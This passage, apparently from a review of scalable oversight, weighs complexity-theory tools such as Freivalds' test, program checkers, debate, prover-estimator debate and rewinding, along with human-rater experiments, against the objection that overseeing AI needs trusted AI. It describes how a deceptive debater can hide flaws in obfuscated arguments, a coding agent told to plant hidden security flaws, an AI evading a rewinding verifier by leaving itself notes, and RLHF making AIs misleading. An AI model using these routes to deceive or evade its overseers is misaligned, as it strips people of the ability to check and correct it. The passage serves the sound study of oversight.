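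None of this makes the outside predictors easier to judge. Before developers can rely on a predictor for steps that nobody has shown to real people, they must explain, as Clymer must, why good results on checkable cases should carry over to cases an adversary has chosen.

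## What can be proved about untrusted helpers

Theoretical computer scientists have methods of judging a helper's work that almost never lead a person who follows them to accept a wrong answer. This is provably true however clever and hostile the helper is, even when an adversary chooses the cases. At least if trust means confidence in the helper's aims or competence, these proofs contradict premise 3 of the circularity objection, which says that help makes people's judgements more reliable only if they have grounds to trust it. But the proofs have conditions that questions about the safety of an AI may not meet.

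### What P versus NP implies about checking

Complexity theorists measure a question's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to answer it grows with its length n. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer within a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. A formula consists of many clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 possible settings, but anyone given one that works can confirm it by going through the clauses once.

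Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can quickly find the answer needs no certificate. P versus NP is the question of whether the reverse is true, meaning that any answer that can be checked quickly can also be found quickly. Most complexity theorists expect that the reverse is false, but nobody had settled the question by early December 2026.

A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was roughly that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, the number of variables. That October, OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-written, computer-checked proofs that it is false, within about a day of each other. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. This does not establish that P = NP, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out about OpenAI's result in *Did OpenAI just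 break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, and it has no practical effect on 3-SAT so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still searches exhaustively on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could hold.

A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm that checking is sometimes much easier than finding, but it would be of limited help in judging AI because it would apply only to claims with short certificates. The claim that some input makes a program delete a file outside its folder has a short certificate, which is the input itself. Most safety claims have the form "no input does this", and such claims generally have no known short certificate.

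It would also apply only to finished work. Suppose somebody could tell whether values chosen for some of the variables in a 3-SAT formula can still be extended to a full solution. They could then solve the formula by fixing one variable at a time, with about 100 questions for 100 variables. So if P ≠ NP, there is no quick general way to judge half-finished solutions, even though finished ones are easy to judge. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* similarly proves that a verifier that can tell whether the beginning of a text can still lead to an acceptable text can make an intractable writing task tractable for a language model. This suggests that good verifiers of this kind will often be hard to build.

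### A random test of a matrix product

Freivalds' test, from the 1970s, lets a weak judge check a strong helper's answer to a problem that is too large for the judge to solve. The task is to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, each with n rows and n columns. For n = 1,000, the product has a million entries, and the schoolbook method needs 1,000 multiplications for each, or a billion in all. An untrusted helper supplies a matrix C that is supposed to equal AB.

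The judge picks a list r of 1,000 random zeros and ones and calculates Br, A(Br) and Cr. Each takes a million multiplications, so one check takes three million. If C is right, A(Br) and Cr are always equal. If C is wrong, they differ at least half the time. To see why, suppose an entry in column j of C is wrong, and the judge has picked every number in r except the jth. At most one of the two possible values for the jth number can make the error cancel out, and the judge picks each value with probability ½.

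For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the helper's answer, C, has 13 instead of 12. With r = (1, 1), the judge gets (10, 22) from A and B and (10, 23) from C, and rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both results are (4, 10), so the judge misses the error.

Twenty independent checks miss an error less than once in a million times, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and they use only 6% of the full calculation's multiplications. Recalculating 20 randomly chosen entries would take even fewer multiplications, but if only one entry were wrong, this would find the error just once in 50,000 times. Freivalds' test does much better because each check combines all the entries.

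Because the judge picks r after receiving C, even a helper that knows exactly how the test works can't pass it with a wrong answer, except by luck. Passing is therefore stronger evidence than a good record on known cases. But the test works because matrix multiplication has a simple algebraic structure, and nobody knows of a similar structure in arguments about whether an AI is honest.

### Checkers that question the program

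In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave a general definition of such tests. A *program checker* receives a program, an input and the program's answer, and it may run the program on further inputs. It has to meet two conditions, apart from a small chance of error that the user can set:

- if the program is right on every input, the checker approves the answer;
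- if the program is wrong on this input, the checker reports a fault.

When the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may do either.

One example is a program that decides whether two networks of dots and lines, G and H, are the same network with the dots in a different order. If it answers yes, the checker asks further questions that should produce a matching between the dots, then compares the lines. If it answers no, the checker secretly picks G or H at random, shuffles the dots, and asks the program whether the result is the same network as G. If G and H are different, a correct program can tell which one the checker picked. If they are the same, their shuffled copies can't be told apart, so the program can only guess which one was picked and will be wrong half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance of missing a false "no" is less than one in a million.

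Blum and Kannan added the rule that a checker must be faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time the suspect program takes to answer. Without this rule, a checker could solve the problem again, perhaps with the same mistake.

Barstad's limit on code length is similarly meant to keep a score function too short to compute which conclusion to favour. But a few lines of code can try every possible proof in turn, so unless running time is also limited, a length limit does more to exclude lists of favoured conclusions than to exclude reasoning.

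The more serious difference is that a checker comes with a proof that it is *sound*, meaning that it catches wrong answers with the stated probability whatever the program does. The speed rule doesn't guarantee soundness, so somebody has to prove it separately, as with the shuffled networks. Barstad's restrictions on score functions come with no such proof, and a score function can be short and fast but still wrong. A score function also relies on the numbers its predictors supply, whereas a checker's soundness doesn't depend on the program's answers being right.

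In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that, in one precise sense, judging statements about software is easier than producing them. They compare an analyser, which works out a true statement about a program, with a verifier, which receives a program and a statement and answers "true" or "don't know". Anyone who has an analyser can turn it into an equally powerful verifier. The reverse works for reasonable verifiers if there are only finitely many possible statements, because an analyser can try them all and combine the ones the verifier confirms. If there are infinitely many, no general method can turn a verifier into an equally powerful analyser.

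This supports Barstad less than the title suggests, because it concerns what is possible in principle, not how much work it takes. Cousot and colleagues also prove that, for any interesting kind of statement about what programs do, no sound verifier can confirm every true one. Some "don't know" answers are therefore unavoidable for claims about software in general, and a score function with limited reach isn't necessarily badly designed.

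### From one adviser to two

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with unlimited power and unknown aims. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover should have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. The questions about shuffled networks are an example.

In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A winning strategy needs a reply to every possible sequence of the opponent's moves, so writing it out could take exponentially many pages.

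Irving and colleagues based debate on the same theory. They proved that if the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, one adviser who hands over a written argument can help it settle exactly the problems in NP, while two opposed advisers who argue perfectly for a polynomial number of turns can help it settle exactly those in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, explain how the turns of a debate add power. If v is the judge's rule and c₁, c₂ and so on are the debaters' statements, the answer y to a question x is correct when

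∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ … ∀c₂ₙ : v(x, y, c₁, c₂, …, c₂ₙ) = true

In words, the first debater can choose an opening statement, and then an answer to each reply the second debater might make, so that the judge's rule always gives the first debater the win. With one statement and no replies, the statement is a certificate that the judge checks. Each further exchange can let the judge decide harder problems.

A single prover can also reach PSPACE, but Shamir's method for this turns the whole question into algebra, so it needs an exact description of every step. Nobody has such a description of human judgement. AI developers can only ask people questions and record the answers, which theorists call *black-box* access. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem about debate still holds when the computation can consult a black box,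 but Shamir's theorem does not. This is the main theoretical reason for having two debaters rather than a single prover.

Debate can also save the judge a lot of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The paper uses *cross-examination*, in which one debater, Alice, writes out a whole calculation and the other, Bob, points to a single step that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks only that step. For a calculation with about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step and three more to check it.

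In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note that debate assumes the debaters have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last assumption especially worrying. Irving and colleagues had hoped training would ensure that one debater is truthful, because they expected lying to be harder than refuting a lie. But to refute a lie by pointing to the wrong step, Bob has to be able to find that step.

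### Flaws that neither side can find

In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters may know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in trials of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers.

Let x be the product of two enormous secret primes. Alice falsely claims that x is prime. To support this, she divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime but does not reveal its factors. But to win, he has to choose a range that contains a factor, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges and repeats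 her claim. If Bob guesses each time, the chance that his range still contains a given factor after six rounds is about one in a million. The judge sees an argument that Bob can't refute, although both debaters know that its conclusion is false.

This problem doesn't arise in the PSPACE theorem because its debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob could factor x. The theorem depends on that assumption, but no real AI has unlimited power, so the problem still matters in practice.

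Barstad's test for contradictions does better here than a debate, because nobody has to find the flaw. Another AI can use the Miller–Rabin test to build a network for the conclusion that x is not prime. If both networks get high scores, people know not to rely on the score function. But Barstad's test works here only because a good independent argument for the truth exists. An obfuscated argument that an AI design is safe may have no equally clear argument against it.

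### Debates between AIs with limited computing power

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires the honest debater to be able to win using not much more computing than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out her reasoning step by step. The other, Bob, can work through the same steps and point out the first one Alice gets wrong. A person then judges only that step, so the number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is.

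The motivating example is a long legal contract drafted by an AI, in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. Paying an expert to read every draft during training would be far too expensive, but under this protocol a person would see only a few sentences of each. The protocol also has a version for human judgements that vary at random.

Its main limitation is that the AIs must be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, given enough time. An argument network has the same requirement. Both methods fail if an AI reaches a true conclusion through pattern recognition that it can't put into steps.

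Debate also resembles Barstad's scheme in that the debaters often need to know what a person would say about a step without asking anyone. In the theorem, they consult the same black box as the judge and always get the right answer. In practice, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the AIs would have to predict the person's answer. Because the theorem assumes perfect predictions, it can't show that predictors will be accurate about steps that an adversary chose.

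*Prover-estimator debate* (2025) removes the need to write everything out. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on it. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice is rewarded only for showing that Bob is wrong in a particular direction, so if neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins.

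Suppose Alice offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can estimate that each has a 90% chance of being true and also say that one of the ten is certainly false. The main claim needs all ten to be true, so he doesn't have to accept it. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low and she gains little.

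But a dishonest Bob can say the same when all ten claims are true, and an honest Alice gains just as little by correcting him. Rewards grow from round to round to make up for this, but this works only if Alice's argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if changing each smaller claim with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A low ρ is better. If two thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most of them do, ρ is about 4. For a chain of ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10.

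A true claim that has no sufficiently stable argument will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people should be suspicious of an argument that combines many vague judgements and depends on every one of them. It is still a real limitation, because mathematical proofs and arguments that a system is secure often have many steps that must all hold.

The protocol also requires AIs that can judge the smaller claims correctly, and it can't split a claim into many parts at once. With q parts, the bound on Bob's computing grows with 2^(3q), a factor of about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten. The protocol's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice could be wrong every time about a rare kind of question without violating it.

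The main theorem was wrong in the first version of the paper because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, which is explained in a version from July 2026. The corrected theorem seems to have the same practical implication, but the error shows why proofs about oversight need checking as carefully as the AI does.

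### Catching a lie by sampling

The three researchers who corrected the theorem also improved the protocol, with Brown-Cohen, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In the improved version, Bob can either show that Alice's argument depends too much on small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of her smaller claims at random and continue the debate on that.

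Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, when in fact a majority do not. She must then be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie, and he does not need to know where the lies are. If Alice says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support her, one lie could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rule forbids arguments like the second one.

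In general, each level of the argument divides Bob's chance of catching a lie by at most ρ. With three levels, 99 claims at each split and ρ = 4, his chance is at least 1 in 64 per debate. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch a lying Alice 99% of the time and would take 300 human judgements, while working through the whole argument would take about 970,000.

This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and each side's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does. Both are large improvements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box. To go further, researchers would have to use knowledge of how people judge, such as which kinds of step they judge reliably. Barstad wants score functions to use this kind of knowledge, but the result doesn't show that they could.

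Sampling can make the second AI unnecessary. Chen and colleagues study computations that are *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements change. The AI states all the judgements its answer relies on and proves that the answer follows from them. The verifier then asks people about a random sample. Suppose the answer can be wrong only if at least 5% of the stated judgements are false. When the answer is wrong, a sample of 60 will then include a false judgement about 95% of the time. Some such condition is necessary, because if the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier may have to check them all. Other researchers have proved that no efficient method works for every computation.

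Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by using something people can do to AIs but not to one another. Their verifier saves the AI's state, asks it a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The AI doesn't remember its first answer, so it can't adjust the second to fit. In a test where a small image classifier stood in for the human judge, the verifier needed a median of about 76 of the classifier's judgements, even for a calculation that contained 67 million.

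This is the strongest theoretical reply to the circularity objection, because no AI has to be honest and the proof holds even against an AI with unlimited computing power. The guarantee does depend on real control over the AI, and it fails if the AI can leave itself a note somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. Barstad's assumption that the AI stays contained would rule this out, but the AI's answer would also have to be robust, and nobody has shown that important arguments about AI safety are robust.

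### When the judge makes mistakes

Most of these theorems assume the judge carries out each check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this assumption and has a fallible person question a language model. The person accepts a claim after it has passed enough checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one. More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

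If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and an organiser checks them all but wrongly sees a problem in 2% of checks, 87% of good schedules will fail. A few powerful checks work much better than many weak ones. With five rounds of Freivalds' test and a 2% chance of a slip in each, a correct matrix product passes about 90% of the time, and a wrong one passes at most about 4% of the time, even if every slip hides an error. In an example with assumed levels of mental effort, Zhang and colleagues similarly find that five rounds of random checks can meet their targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort does not.

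These results suggest that Barstad should want steps that are easy to judge and very unlikely to be misjudged, not just small. Zhang and colleagues need someone to supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person makes a mistake. They do not measure these limits, and their simulations used a second language model instead of people.

Mistakes matter even more if the verdicts are used to train the debaters. Lechner and colleagues point out that training may never find a winning strategy for the honest debater, even if one exists. In their model, the debaters can learn about the judge's rule only from verdicts. For some problems, opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

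They also prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels eventually add little more than k mistakes. In debate, a learner can master some problems after d mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts on those problems cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. This is a worst case, and wrong verdicts may do less harm on real problems, but it is a reason not to assume that a judge who is right 99% of the time will produce an AI that is right 99% of the time.

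Developers can still learn what a person wants from a mistaken judgement if they work out what the person believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, return to the robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball. A rater who approves of the video thinks that the hand is holding the ball. If developers know this, they can count the approval in favour of grasping the ball rather than placing an empty hand in front of it.

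In the mathematical version, a person assigns a value to each feature of an outcome that they care about. Their feedback is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strongly they believe the feature is present. Developers who know the beliefs can solve for the values if the beliefs vary enough. Suppose a rater values a grasped ball at 5 and a scratched ball at −3, but believes that grasps and scratches always occur together. Their feedback will always be 2 or 0, which would also be true if the values were 3 and −1. To tell the two pairs of values apart, developers need feedback on cases where the rater believes that one happened without the other.

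This is more ambitious than Barstad's plan to count only reliable judgements, because it also uses the unreliable ones. But it requires knowing what the person believes and what the AI really did. Lang and Forré suggest that an approximate model of human beliefs, perhaps built from an existing AI system, may be enough if it can represent everything the exact model could. They have not tested this, and using an AI system this way would again require trusting an AI's account of human judgement.

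### Guarantees that come from observed results

Ordinary conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee without requiring proof that any particular check works. It uses cases with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level, such as 5%, on new cases of the same kind. This is of little use against an adversary who can supply cases of a different kind.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid the need for similar cases by adjusting the threshold as they go. An AI agent proposes several actions, and a group of weaker AIs scores each one. The system subtracts a penalty from actions whose scores differ a lot from those of a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. After each action, people find out whether it did harm, and the weight λ of the penalty changes by the rule

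λ(next) = λ(now) + η × (harm − α)

where harm is 1 or 0, α is the rate of harm that people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 5%, one harmful action raises the weight by as much as 19 safe actions lower it. The long-run rate of harm will then be at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

A test of this method used 300 real software problems. A coding agent had instructions to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution about half the time, and ten weaker AIs reviewed the code. With a 5% target for choosing flawed code, the system chose it in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the safe fallback solved 12.0%, while always choosing the most thorough solution solved 29.0% but accepted a flaw 55.0% of the time. The method therefore met its safety target but lost most of the stronger agent's advantage in solving problems.

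The guarantee holds only if people have a fallback that is known to be safe and learn afterwards whether each action did harm, and they may not have either. It therefore doesn't cover the cases behind the circularity objection, in which people can't tell good work from bad. It also limits only the average rate of harm, which isn't enough if a single action could do irreversible harm.

### What all the theorems take as given

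For matrices, 3-SAT and software, somebody has to specify the problem correctly. A computer-checked proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what it is meant to mean. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the formal statement was correct, though it gave a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. One person could do that because computer scientists agree on what 3-SAT is, whereas they have no comparable definition of a safe AI.

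The theorems about debate and robust computations replace a complete specification with human judgements about small steps. But as Zhang and colleagues observe, they define correctness by those judgements. If everyone believes that deleting a shortcut deletes the file it points to, then the answer that follows from this belief counts as correct in a doubly-efficient debate, and an honest debater who knows that the file remains will lose.

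Robustness protects against a small number of wrong judgements. Chen and colleagues suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random errors but not shared ones. Barstad wants score functions to determine which people are right about which steps. The theorems take that information as given, so they can't show that a score function has got it right.

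## Experiments on when human judgements are reliable

Barstad's scheme needs a program that can predict which human judgements will be right. Experiments with human raters provide evidence about whether this is possible, and about the more common hope that people judge better with AI help.

The relevance of these experiments to the circularity objection depends on what the AI was trying to do. In most of them, the AI tried to give correct help and sometimes failed. In a few, the experimenters told the AI to argue for a false answer or to steer people towards a bad decision. Only those few come close to testing help from an AI whose aims are unknown.

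### Choosing between a person and an AI

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions from eight datasets to find out whether people and AI make different mistakes. If they do, a rule that picks the right one for each question could be more accurate than either alone. Such a rule resembles a simple score function, because it decides when a human judgement should count.

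| Dataset | Questions | What the rater decides |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 1,227 | Which proposed answers to a question about a culture are true |
| Attune | 800 | Which of two AI replies the user preferred |
| SafeAgentBench | 640 | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse |
| Liar's Bench | 464 | Whether an AI's last message is deceptive |
| BBEH-Safety | 300 | The answer to a reasoning puzzle |
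| FACTS Search | 300 | The answer to a factual question that takes some searching |
| Difference Awareness | 120 | The answer to a question about bias and fairness |
| SHADE-Arena | 106 | Whether an AI agent is behaving suspiciously |

These questions are harder for AI than most. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty datasets, looking for ones on which a test model was right less than 70% of the time, because nobody can improve much on an AI that is nearly always right. The two main models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, were also much weaker than the strongest models available when the study appeared.

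At least three people answered each question under each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

- Some raters had no help.
- Some saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason.
- Some worked through subtasks that Gemini had written. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, left the others to the rater, and combined them all into a final answer for the rater to review.

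None of this help was meant to mislead anyone.

Groups of people without help were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the groups were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0%. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's errors (0.41), so comparing an AI with other AIs may expose fewer of its mistakes than comparing it with people.

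Shi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing whose answer counts. The simplest compares two confidence scores, c(human) and c(AI), after adjusting them on practice questions so that they correspond to the chance of being right:

use the human answer if c(human) > c(AI), and otherwise the AI's.

A second rule uses the human answer whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. A third uses both scores to estimate each side's chance of being right. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment method and pairing of people with a model, the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better source alone. Over all the test questions, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people reached about 68%, against 67% for Sonnet alone and 79% for a perfect choice between their answers. The accuracy of the best rules is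 slightly overstated because the researchers picked them after seeing the test results.

The rules failed because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 68% for Gemini and only 64% for the level of agreement among human raters. The failures were also concentrated in the three datasets about robot safety and deception, where three different rules all missed about 59% of the cases in which people could have corrected the AI. On the other five datasets, they jointly missed only 3% or 4%.

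A simple rule had worked better in an earlier study of a single task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict. The rule accepted this verdict if confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used a majority vote of human raters. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, majority votes among the 475 raters on 80.6%, and the combination on 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

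Under this rule, people decided only 280 of the sentences. They were right on 71.3% of these, and the AI was right on 60.5%. People did worse on these sentences than on the full set, so the rule had not found the questions on which people are reliable. The combination improved only because the AI did even worse. Barstad instead needs a rule that picks out cases where people are nearly always right, even if it ignores the rest.

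*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried to extend this success to nine sets of questions, with more than 420 raters. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, majorities of human raters on 49.9%, and the best combination of the two on 69.3%. The experiment was far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from no gain. On the three sets about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This failure matters because detecting deception is one of the main jobs people want oversight to do.

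The quality of the signal can differ between systems that are similarly accurate. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5% correctly. To reach a target accuracy of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

### What help does to people's mistakes

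In the study by Shi and colleagues, help changed overall accuracy only slightly, but it changed which questions people got right. This table splits the questions by whether the model got them right on its own. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Raters | All questions | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
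| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Groups of raters were right on more than a third of the questions that a model got wrong when they worked without help, but on only about a fifth when they had that model's help. The researchers recruited raters separately for each condition and can't show that assignment was random, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. But the drop is large and similar for two very different kinds of help.

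For example, one user had asked an AI whether any studies had found music to have bad effects on hormones. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended with a question about a film the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, as did all three raters without help. Gemini's subtasks included the criticism that the user's message did not mention a film, and the conclusion that the other reply was better. All three raters who saw these subtasks preferred the other reply, as did all three who saw Sonnet's suggestions. Gemini's criticism was reasonable, because the user's earlier messages were missing from the question, but the raters still chose the wrong answer.

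Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune, although they could not see which answer was Sonnet's favourite. Either the reasons for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or people and Sonnet tended to make the same mistakes. Help improved accuracy by more than 30 points on the questions about bias and fairness. On the factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26.3 points, probably in part because Sonnet wrote them without web search.

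Jain and colleagues found a form of help that avoided most of this harm. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 and varied what each group saw of an AI fact-checker's work. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Raters who saw only search results and quotations from web pages were right 73.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong.

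Quotations partly answer the circularity objection. The system guaranteed that each one came from the web page, so a rater could rely on that much without trusting the AI's conclusion. A hostile AI could still quote accurately and leave out everything that contradicts its conclusion. The AI in this experiment could make mistakes, but it had no reason to mislead raters in this way.

With evidence-only help and majority voting, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate. A score function trained on the first round to predict when help works would soon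 have been out of date.

Xu and colleagues saw similar over-reliance. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was uncertain, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Almost all the reliable gain came from questions the AI got right.

They also tested what happens when an AI splits a question into parts, which matters for argument networks. Splitting raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, though each figure rests on a small number of questions. It did not improve the detection of deception. When given a conversation about gardening, the AI wrote subtasks about the gardening advice, and no subtask covered whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. In this example, dividing up the material hid a flaw without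 any AI having to hide it deliberately.

Earlier experiments with critiques had been more encouraging. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked people to list the flaws in summaries, some of which contained a flaw that a human writer had planted and tried to hide. People who could see eight AI-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them, each with a margin of about 5 points. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, about the same as the 73% for raters working alone, so the assisted raters weren't just accepting whatever the AI wrote. The AI that wrote the critiques was not deliberately misleading, however.

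Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced a stronger critic, CriticGPT, trained to review computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that human raters had marked as flawless, but it sometimes invented bugs. Teams of people and critics caught about as many bugs as the critics did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so people contributed mainly by rejecting false reports.

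In the wider research on human–AI teams, too, AI help often disappoints. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 studies, which found that such teams frequently do worse than one of their members would alone. Teams are more likely to gain if the people start out better than the AI, but scalable oversight is meant for cases where the AI is better. Much of this research used weak AI systems and narrow tasks such as predicting incomes, so it is only a rough guide to present systems.

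### When an AI argues for the wrong answer

Debate experiments include an AI that tries to mislead people, because one of the two debaters must defend the false answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe mixed early results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study with weaker AI models as judges found no consistent benefit when the debaters lacked that advantage.

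More recent trials let people start with their own opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about Covid-19 before and after talking to AI. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In another 448, one copy argued for a randomly chosen side, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

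The average for the single adviser combines two strong, opposite effects. People ended with the right answer in 74.7% of the 83 sessions where they had started out wrong and the adviser argued for the truth. They kept the right answer in only 49.3% of the 140 sessions where they had started out right and the adviser argued against them.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in five experiments about little-known technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater or adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but stayed about the same among those who heard from a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only moderately above it.

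Together, these trials are fairly good evidence that a misleading AI does less harm when an equally capable AI argues against it. Barstad's scheme relies on a similar effect by rewarding rival AIs for exposing each other's contradictions. But the experimenters ensured that one debater always argued for the truth, which nobody could guarantee with AIs whose aims are unknown.

Wen and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF can also make an AI misleading, without any instruction to mislead. This suggests that the experiments with fallible helpers are somewhat optimistic, because nobody had trained Sonnet or Gemini to win the approval of the particular people they were helping. Their training therefore hadn't favoured mistakes that those people would miss.

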